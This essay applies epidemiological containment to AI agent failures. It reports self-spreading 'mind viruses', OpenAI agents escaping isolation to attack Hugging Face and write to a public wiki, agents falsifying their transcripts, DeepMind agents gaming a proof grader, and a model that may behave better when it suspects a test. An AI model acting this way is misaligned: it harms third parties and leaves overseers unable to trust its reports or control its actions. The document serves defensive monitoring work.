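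Critics had other objections. Fox Business' *Vaunted Ebola Vaccine Faces Questions* described the trial as a compromise because it randomised groups instead of individuals. The researchers also stopped assigning rings to delayed vaccination after an interim analysis, although the result had not met the strict statistical standard for stopping early. Their safety board had thought they were unlikely to recruit many more rings as the epidemic declined. The US National Academies judged the evidence of efficacy only suggestive.

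The review *Ebolavirus* raises another possible bias, that medical teams were not equally present in both groups. Their visits might have made people more careful. If so, unvaccinated people in the immediate rings should have benefited too, but 0.6% of eligible people there who never had the vaccine caught Ebola, compared with 0.5% in the delayed rings. The two groups also had almost the same number of early cases, 20 and 21. The vaccine therefore probably protected those who received it. Nobody vaccinated in the 51 immediate rings became a later case, whereas seven of the 47 delayed rings had later cases among eligible people. If the vaccine did nothing, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 trials.

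The trial provides much weaker evidence that rings stop outbreaks. The relevant estimate, in the last row of the table, has an interval wide enough to include no benefit. Rings also started late, about ten days after the first patient's symptoms. In the delayed rings, 21 of the 37 cases among eligible people began within ten days of random assignment, so even a vaccine that worked perfectly after ten days would have missed more than half of them.

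The design would suit an operator with an untested repair. The operator could give the repair to some rings at once and to others an hour later, and learn whether it works while already using it.

### The foot-and-mouth culls of 2001

After foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, appeared in Britain in February 2001, the government slaughtered animals in a ring around each outbreak. It aimed to kill susceptible animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48. It decided against vaccination, largely because tests at the time could not reliably tell vaccinated animals from infected ones, so vaccinating would have delayed the return of meat exports. The epidemic ended that September after 2,026 confirmed outbreaks. Officials had killed about four million animals to control the disease, and over two million more because movement bans had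 left farmers unable to feed or sell them.

Supporters of culling on neighbouring farms relied on models in which the disease spread mainly over short distances and slaughter at infected farms alone was too slow. Critics replied that new cases had peaked at about the time this culling began, so the ban on moving animals and faster slaughter at infected farms may already have been working. They also argued that sharing a boundary with an infected farm was a poor measure of exposure, and that many of those herds were healthy.

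Deleting every copy in contact with a failed one would be the same kind of measure. An operator could make it reversible by saving the copies first, and could define each ring by what the copies had read rather than by something convenient, such as which server they ran on.

### What a vaccine for a copy would be

The simplest vaccine for a copy would be a warning in its instructions that describes the failure and how to avoid it. An operator can add one to a running copy in seconds, but it works only if the copy can recognise the danger. A patch changes the copy's weights or the software around it. It can remove a weakness the copy can't see, but may take days to develop and may alter other behaviour. The operator could also remove a permission, such as the ability to edit shared files. The copy might still fail, but it would have one less way to pass the failure on. It would also lose the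 ability to do work that required the permission.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested warnings against what they call mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. They created the viruses through a simple form of artificial evolution, in which a language model wrote variants of a message and those that spread best became the basis for the next generation. They then tested the evolved messages in two settings.

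#### Teams of six

In the first setting, six agents shared a coding project. One carried the virus in its instructions and could only send messages. The viruses promoted concern for whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, or the supremacy of AI over humans. At the end, each agent was told that its working memory was about to disappear and could write down what mattered to it. An agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly advocated the virus's idea.

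The milder ideas spread in most of the models tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents dropped their work, wrote scripts to keep the message in place and discussed "purging" teammates who had not joined. More serious actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent a request to the service that holds configuration data about the cloud machine it was running on.

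When the first agent could reach every teammate, it caused many of these infections directly. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore also tested a setup in which it could contact only one teammate, which had to pass the idea to the rest. Few viruses spread beyond that teammate. The first agent could infect many others, but those it infected usually caused few new cases.

#### Chains of pairs

The second setting tested longer chains. Each agent had a file called SOUL.md, which it could edit and which the software inserted into its instructions whenever it started. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, then lost their working memory and kept only their files. Any infected agent then exchanged messages with new agents.

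Ideas often changed as they passed from agent to agent. For example, a message about America's importance to AI became one about the importance of a type of computer hardware and operating system. Viruses that included instructions to copy the text word for word lasted better, and some kept their content through ten steps. Viruses that had evolved on chains could therefore spread two steps, but most of those evolved for direct contact could not.

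Papadopoulos and colleagues also made four viruses that each carried out an action: advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly altering files, deleting a user's files, or running an unknown installation script. Of the infected agents, 88% stored the virus in SOUL.md and infected 55% of the agents they met next. The other 12% stored it in ordinary files and infected 17%, mostly because they forgot or ignored it when they restarted. On average, infected agents passed the virus on in about half of their meetings, so R would exceed 1 if each met more than two others.

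Based on these figures, removing agents' permission to edit SOUL.md might lower the infection rate from about 50% to 17%, if they stored every virus in an ordinary file instead. An agent that met four others would then cause about 0.7 new cases instead of two. Nobody has tested this, and agents without an editable SOUL.md might remember their other files better.

Resistance depended on the model and on the virus. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the teams, but it was about as susceptible to the action viruses as Claude Haiku 4.5 was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the action viruses completely. When it started with one in SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned its partner. Agents with other tasks spread the viruses less, mainly because the work distracted them.

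#### The warning

A short warning worked better than any other change to the agents' circumstances. It described self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on to the next agent. With this warning in SOUL.md, the action viruses stopped spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve viruses that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none had spread beyond one step. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the virus.

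The warning worked because every successful virus contained an explicit instruction to spread, which was what the warning described. A failure that nobody designed to spread may contain no such instruction. The cheating in Vaid's experiments spread through ordinary code, and warnings had little effect once the system had accepted a cheat. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test naturally arising viruses, and they tested the warning only on the action viruses in the chains. They also point out that a cleverer attack might persuade an agent to ignore its instructions altogether.

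Warnings may also make copies overcautious. One warned agent refused a message and apologised in case it had been a genuine systems test. Copies often have good reason to ask colleagues to pass something on, such as a safety notice, and an overcautious copy might refuse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but limited threat at present. Their method produced only one virus that spread through posts on a simulated social network, and that virus also used ordinary malicious code. They also searched 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no clear case of sustained spread between agents.

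### Whether an operator needs rings

The warning in *Mind Viruses* is a single paragraph of text, and an operator could add it to a million copies as easily as to a hundred. Warning every copy would remove the need to look for contacts and the risk of missing some. Ring vaccination has been useful in medicine because vaccines have drawbacks that a paragraph of text mostly lacks. Foege had too little vaccine, and the researchers in Guinea didn't know whether theirs worked. The old smallpox vaccine can cause serious harm, and *Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain* gives this as one reason why models of a possible smallpox attack usually favour targeted vaccination.

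Some repairs for copies would have similar drawbacks. If a patch requires each copy to stop for an hour, patching a million copies would lose a million hours of work. If an outbreak is likely to end after 50 cases, and each case has 100 contacts, patching only the rings would lose about 5,000 hours. But if the patch takes one second, patching every copy would lose less than 280 hours, and saving that time isn't worth the risk of missing a contact.

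The saving also disappears as an outbreak grows. After 10,000 cases with 100 contacts each, the rings would require up to a million patches. If the operator included contacts of contacts and each ring contained 2,500 copies, 400 cases could require as many. The operator can use these figures to set a rule for when to switch to universal patching, as Kretzschmar and colleagues asked health planners to do.

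A repair that harms some copies can be worth applying to contacts but not to the rest of the population. Suppose a patch reliably prevents the failure but disables 2% of the copies that receive it. If 20% of contacts would otherwise fail, patching 1,000 of them prevents 200 failures and disables 20 copies. If only 0.1% of other copies would fail, patching 1,000 of them prevents one failure and still disables 20 copies.

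An operator may not know about such harm in advance. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update was meant to help the company's security software detect a new kind of attack. A mismatch between the update and the software made the program read beyond the end of its data, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers could no longer start properly and download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The incident was a shared-cause failure, because the computers had all received the same faulty update rather than infecting one another. An operator that patches every copy at once takes the same risk, especially if it relies on those copies to install the next patch.

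Patching the rings first would limit the damage from a faulty patch. Unlike a canary release, which starts with a small group of ordinary copies, this approach would start with the copies that have most to gain from the patch. If the patch worked there and did no harm, the operator could give it to all copies. This would be too slow if the number of affected copies doubled every minute. In that case, the operator could temporarily remove a permission from all copies, such as the ability to message one another, while it tests the patch on a few rings.

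Even a successful ring leaves most of the population as vulnerable as before. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox after its eradication because the virus had no animal host to return from. But a harmful file in an archive could restart an outbreak among copies years later. An operator that has stopped an outbreak with rings still needs to give the tested patch to all its running copies, and to any archived copy before restarting it.

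## Outbreaks among AI agents in 2026, and hosts that can reason

In three incidents in 2026, AI agents helped one another cheat on their tasks. Nobody had set these up as tests of contagion, and in two of them nearly all the agents ran on a single model. They are the closest thing so far to an outbreak among copies, and an investigator can ask the usual questions about each: which agent was the first case, how the failure spread, how fast it grew, who noticed and what ended it. The answers also show a weakness in the comparison with disease, because AI agents, unlike viruses, can work out that someone is looking for them.

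### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

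Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for the evaluator METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. Their inquiry stops at 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an early alert, and Willison (2026) gives the date on which OpenAI discovered the attack in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

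| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains full control of OpenAI's internal software store and finds other agents already trading help there |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' traffic causes an outage. OpenAI investigates and switches to a fresh store, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up one new board by 17:00 and the main one at about 23:00 |
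| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers the attack |

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same software store, and left a message there asking for ideas. It was the first case on that board, but other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, and similar boards had been appearing in OpenAI's training since May. A failure that starts independently in several places probably has a shared cause.

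The main shared cause was impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these targets. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means at least 20,000, and at least 30% of them had impossible tasks, then at least 6,000 agents were susceptible and at most a fifth of those joined the board.

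Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If each agent had recruited others, the number would have been doubling about every half-hour. Over the next three hours the count rose only to 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Neither doubling time means much, because agents found the board themselves while searching the same store. The count therefore depended on how many agents were stuck and searching. More arrived as OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

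The attack on Hugging Face looks more like transmission. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. The share of agents on the board who took part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it". The shared cause still mattered, since 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their work, while 21 mentioned helping their peers.

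The agents were also acting on a false belief. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

Many agents stopped on 12 July, including all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Nobody knows why they stopped. Hundreds of ordinary participants may have stopped for the same reason, so it is unclear what effect losing the coordinators had, or whether coordinators should be isolated first in a future outbreak. Hugging Face ended the remaining activity. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline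 of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was the source only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

#### What could have stopped it

OpenAI's first opportunity came before the tests began, when it could have removed tasks it knew to be impossible and let agents report any others and finish. This would have only partly solved the problem, since many of Vaid's agents cheated even though they were allowed to report impossible tasks.

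The second came between 4 and 6 July. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness that had given agents control of the store, and erased the messages. It did not notice the board, which it would have found by tracing the heavy traffic back to what the agents had written. The tests restarted with another shared store, and agents were exchanging messages within about 20 hours.

In the third, almost 54 hours passed between the creation of the main board and the discovery that opened Hugging Face's servers. A person who checked the store once a day would have been in time, whereas administrators had only minutes to respond to the Slammer worm. The signs were plain. In a sample of the store's other entries, over 90% related to cheating on security tasks and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use, although OpenAI did not copy those records until 20 July. The attack was also noisy, since most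 of the agents' 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Anderson notes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring for these tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's product guardrails would have detected the incident. According to CyberScoop, staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem is not resolved. These measures would have been fast enough for this outbreak. Ring containment would have added little because every agent that used the board was a contact of every other, so the ring would have included them all.

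### The German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents had a research task with a time limit and permission to read web pages but not to write on them. They found a way to write anyway, and used DseWiki, a largely dormant public German wiki for programmers, to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, report more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, though each name is not necessarily a separate agent.

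Willison dates the first test edits, on a practice page for this kind of wiki, to 11 May and the first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned up. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, and fell to zero on 22 June. A last burst of activity, on a different topic, came at the start of July.

These dates alone can't show how much the behaviour spread between agents. All the agents had the same deadline, and so the same reason to look for help, and the surge may only mean that OpenAI was running more agents that week. It is also unclear how they found such an obscure site. Willison guesses that training rewarded earlier agents for using it, so later agents already had its location in their weights. This would resemble what epidemiologists call vertical transmission, in which an infection passes from parent to child. If he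 is right, deleting every page would not have removed that information from the weights.

The moderator served well as a sentinel but had nobody to report to. A warning that reached OpenAI on 2 June and led it to stop the agents would have prevented most of the edits. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the problem, and it confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September.

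Outside researchers found the pages in late August, three months after the first posts. They worked out what kinds of old website such agents could write to, then searched them. Health workers do much the same when they look for patients house to house instead of waiting at the clinic. After the researchers published, others joined the search. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported agents on a dozen more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones.

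OpenAI had a much simpler option. An agent allowed only to read should never change a web page, so a single change is as clear a signal as a connection to an unused internet address. A program that checked for changes could have alerted the company on 11 May. A log of every page the agents had changed would then have identified the other sites without volunteers.

A duty to report would have helped people outside the company. Doctors must notify health authorities of certain diseases because the clinic that sees the first patient can't know who else is affected. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission told reporters that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors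 AI companies, told Nolan that existing American transparency laws would not have covered either OpenAI incident.

### The mathematicians who cheated

Google DeepMind asked 100 agents, all running on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, write to one another and read a library where the system automatically stored every accepted proof. In the agents' instructions, DeepMind forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to cheat would earn no credit. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Clark, in *Import AI 472*, describe the outcome.

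The agents began at 11:18 and had honestly solved 37 problems by 12:15. Then an agent called prover-theta discovered that the grader would accept a worthless proof if the agent changed what the symbols in the theorem meant. The system filed this proof in the library with the genuine ones, where other agents looking for good techniques found it, worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, and the outbreak ended because there were no more problems.

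By then 9% of the agents had cheated without hesitation, 5% had cheated after first holding back, 24% had objected and 62% had noticed nothing. Cases had risen from one to 14 in 27 minutes, doubling about every seven minutes if the other 13 agents all learned the trick from earlier cases. Most agents did not cheat because they never noticed the trick. Of the 38 that noticed it, 14 cheated and 24 refused.

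The agents that changed their minds did so because they saw false proofs pass without punishment and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Each solved problem also disappeared from the pool, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to one that cheated.

One objector, Prover-beta, audited the library, warned three colleagues, filed formal reports and stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored order. Another, Prover-rho, confirmed that the trick worked but declined to use it, then posted a public warning and quit. They and others sent complaints to a feedback channel that they thought went to the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over. The objectors couldn't remove a false proof or challenge a claim themselves.

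A short quarantine for proofs would have been the most useful tool. If the system had held each proof for half an hour before filing it, and a second checker had examined it in that time, the library would have spread nothing during the 27 minutes that mattered. The trick later travelled by private message too, so a quarantine would have slowed the outbreak but might not have stopped it. An alarm on the number of solutions would have been less reliable, because the rate only about doubled, from 0.65 problems a minute to 1.26. The problems themselves were more suspicious than the rate, since they included conjectures that nobody had ever proved.

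Someone reading the complaints would have had only minutes to act. But a program could have paused the grader as soon as two agents independently reported the same flaw, and a person could then have investigated for as long as necessary.

### Recognising a test

Unlike a blood test, a test of behaviour is less dependable if the subject can guess that it is a test. One DeepMind agent, prover-phi, decided that the organisers had planted the open problems to see who would cheat. The guess was apparently wrong, because the researchers had set out to study collaboration, but prover-phi went on to demand that they strip the cheats of credit. Its demand is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave if it thought nobody was checking.

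The UK AI Security Institute met the same difficulty after an incident of its own. In a July 2026 security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so the model either disbelieved this or wasn't deterred by it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so they may have become better behaved or they may behave better when they suspect a test.

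When failed sentinel copies recognise a test and behave well during it, the operator misses cases, just as with a less sensitive test. If nine in ten failed copies do this, the outbreak is, on average, ten times as large when the operator discovers it as it would be if none did.

That calculation assumes that each copy guesses independently. Copies with the same weights and similar experience will often notice the same clue, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files, and then all of them may pass. Adding sentinels won't help. The operator would do better to make the check indistinguishable from work, for example by replaying a real task from the logs, or to inspect records of what copies have already done in ordinary use, the kind of record in which the OpenAI boards were visible.

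### Falsified evidence

Patients forget things and sometimes lie, but they seldom get the chance to alter their hospital records, whereas some of OpenAI's agents altered the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had made the record show something that had not happened. At least a fifth of the agents expressed an interest in tampering.

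The altered passages were small trials that were easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool a scorer they imagined, not people. They rarely discussed hiding from humans, though they often discussed getting past automatic security checks. But the 7% figure is probably too low, because the investigators' search missed at least one known case and a fully successful alteration would leave no trace.

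The best protection against incomplete evidence was having a second record. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Epidemiologists similarly compare two separate lists of patients to estimate how many cases are missing from both. The comparison becomes unreliable if the agents can change both records, and here they nearly could. By 19 July agents had gained control of the computers that held the board, and OpenAI did not copy its contents until the next day. An operator should therefore copy the evidence at the first sign of trouble, to a place no agent can reach.

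The investigators could read only a fraction of the transcripts themselves, so they spent about $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents to read the rest. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, which made them poor investigators wherever they shared those agents' blind spots. They often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

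Human investigators have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which left out the agents' later intrusion into the company's systems. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on a company's goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge considering whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

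### Cases that look for company

OpenAI's stuck agents looked for one another, whereas most sick people don't seek out others with the same illness. When the agents succeeded, their reasoning expressed delight, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" A failure that makes copies seek contact raises its own reproduction number, so that number can't be predicted from how often healthy copies communicate.

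The agents also organised themselves. About ten hours after setting up the board, PHASEONE10841 met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and handed over its notes. While this successor was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Other agents gave up their chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, sometimes after colleagues pressured them. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to take orders from other agents contributed to this deference.

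The board's effect on agents that would otherwise have behaved well is harder to determine. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The figure of more than 90% joining the attack therefore applies to a self-selected group, and the rate among ordinary copies could be far lower. An operator could measure the difference by showing the same board to fresh copies, half with solvable tasks and half with impossible ones.

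### What a partial clean-up leaves behind

Anderson argues that any process that removes some groups of rogue agents favours the most persistent and best hidden. Suppose 100 groups are using unauthorised channels, 90 of them openly and 10 in hiding. A clean-up removes 90% of the open groups but only 10% of the hidden ones, leaving nine of each. If they grow back to 100 in the same proportions, 50 will be hidden. A second clean-up would leave five open groups and 45 hidden ones, but the operator would mainly see the fall in open groups.

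The argument holds only if new groups inherit the habits of the survivors. Anderson's example is the board that OpenAI erased without noticing and that agents later set up again. This is weak evidence of selection, because the erasure left no messages behind and PHASEONE10841 did not know about the board that had started a few hours before its own. The same model, given the same impossible tasks, probably had the same idea again. Repeated outbreaks in a village that keeps drinking from a contaminated well likewise don't show that the bacteria have become hardier.

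The agents on the German wiki adapted without any group having to die out. On 19 June one agent noticed that the moderator seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order. It thought of making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet and told the others, and agents began making them.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, suggests that people who manage populations of AI agents could learn from research on antibiotic resistance and counter-insurgency. Bacteria become resistant because the survivors of a treatment multiply, so the treatment has to be thorough. Insurgents study their opponents and recruit people with a grievance, so it also helps to reveal little about how one finds them and to address grievances, such as the impossible task OpenAI's agents were given.

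The wiki agents behaved more like insurgents in this respect. Chassang also thinks that ideas multiplied at Hugging Face more than agents did. Official accounts describe agents using the board and their visible successes to persuade others to join, but do not describe agents starting copies of themselves. Switching off the most active agents would therefore achieve little if the board stayed up for new ones to read.

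In a thorough clean-up, the operator would pause all the copies, save the board as evidence, close the route they used to reach it, withdraw the tasks that drove them there, and only then restart the copies. Watching quietly first might uncover more of the hidden groups, but it would also have given OpenAI's agents more time to attack. Whether to watch first depends on how much harm the copies can do in the meantime.

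Selection could still work through training. Anderson notes that some OpenAI models took part in these exchanges while in training, and that future models will almost certainly train on accounts of the incident. He expects a small effect, which could grow if such incidents recur. A discussion on the LessWrong page of the user Expertium raises the possibility that closing one channel after another will eventually teach models to hide messages inside innocent text. People closing a channel now and then would add little to this pressure, but OpenAI has begun to use automatic monitors that catch attempts in every training run, which would add more.

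### Copies that report trouble

The ability to reason can also help the operator. A copy that sees a sibling fail can refuse to join in, warn others or tell a person, and it may notice a failure that no test was designed to catch. The Next Web notes that the DeepMind library that spread the trick also let honest agents discover it, so cutting off communication would have prevented that discovery too. Clark sees shared channels as a chance for people to watch agents and step in.

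At DeepMind, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating objected. If each agent that learns of a failure independently has a 63% chance of objecting, the chance that the first five all keep quiet is less than 1%. That would be faster detection than almost any sentinel network achieves. But in about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it.

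Several differences could explain the contrast. The DeepMind agents had a channel for complaints, while one OpenAI agent considered notifying somebody but concluded that there was no user to tell. The honest DeepMind agents lost problems they might have solved because others cheated, so they stood to gain by complaining, whereas OpenAI's agents expected to benefit from one another's cheating. Most of the OpenAI agents on the board had come there looking for a way to cheat. The two groups also ran on different models.

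OpenAI's agents respected some limits and were willing to accept rules, but they treated the board as the authority. One agent refused to take part in the attack because it considered it malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher whose data it wanted, and obeyed when a third vetoed the email as manipulation. Agents also used "hold" and "veto" messages to avoid damaging one another's work, and often respected them.

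Chassang's simulations suggest that AI agents' good intentions last only under the right conditions. The agents run farms that grow barley or hops, trade the two to make beer, and divide the beer between humans and their own expansion. A farm that gives half its beer to humans has half as much to expand with as one that keeps everything, so generous farms soon disappear. They last longer if they refuse to trade with selfish ones, but strict refusal ruins them once they are a minority, because they have few partners left. The longest-lasting principle in the simulations was to share and to exclude others only while enough farms did the same.

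The DeepMind objectors were in that minority position. A strike like prover-beta's could not stop the cheats and would only leave them whatever problems were still unsolved. Chassang's farmers could at least refuse to deal with a selfish partner, but the objectors had no way to punish the cheats. DeepMind's researchers draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities look after shared resources, and recommend giving agents ways to settle disputes and impose gradually stronger penalties.

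Such powers would need safeguards. In a competition, an agent can gain by falsely accusing a rival, and a majority of failing agents could vote to exclude the honest ones. A complaint should therefore trigger a check instead of a penalty. Copies that have themselves failed should also be able to complain. Prover-zeta and prover-iota both cheated but still sent the organisers a technical description of the flaw.

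An operator could also ask uninvolved copies. When the UK institute separately asked Mythos 5 about the kind of attack it had carried out, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A fresh copy might likewise recognise a failure that a copy deep in a task had rationalised. There is also reason to ask a different model, since some GPT-5.6 Sol readers sided with the agents they were investigating.
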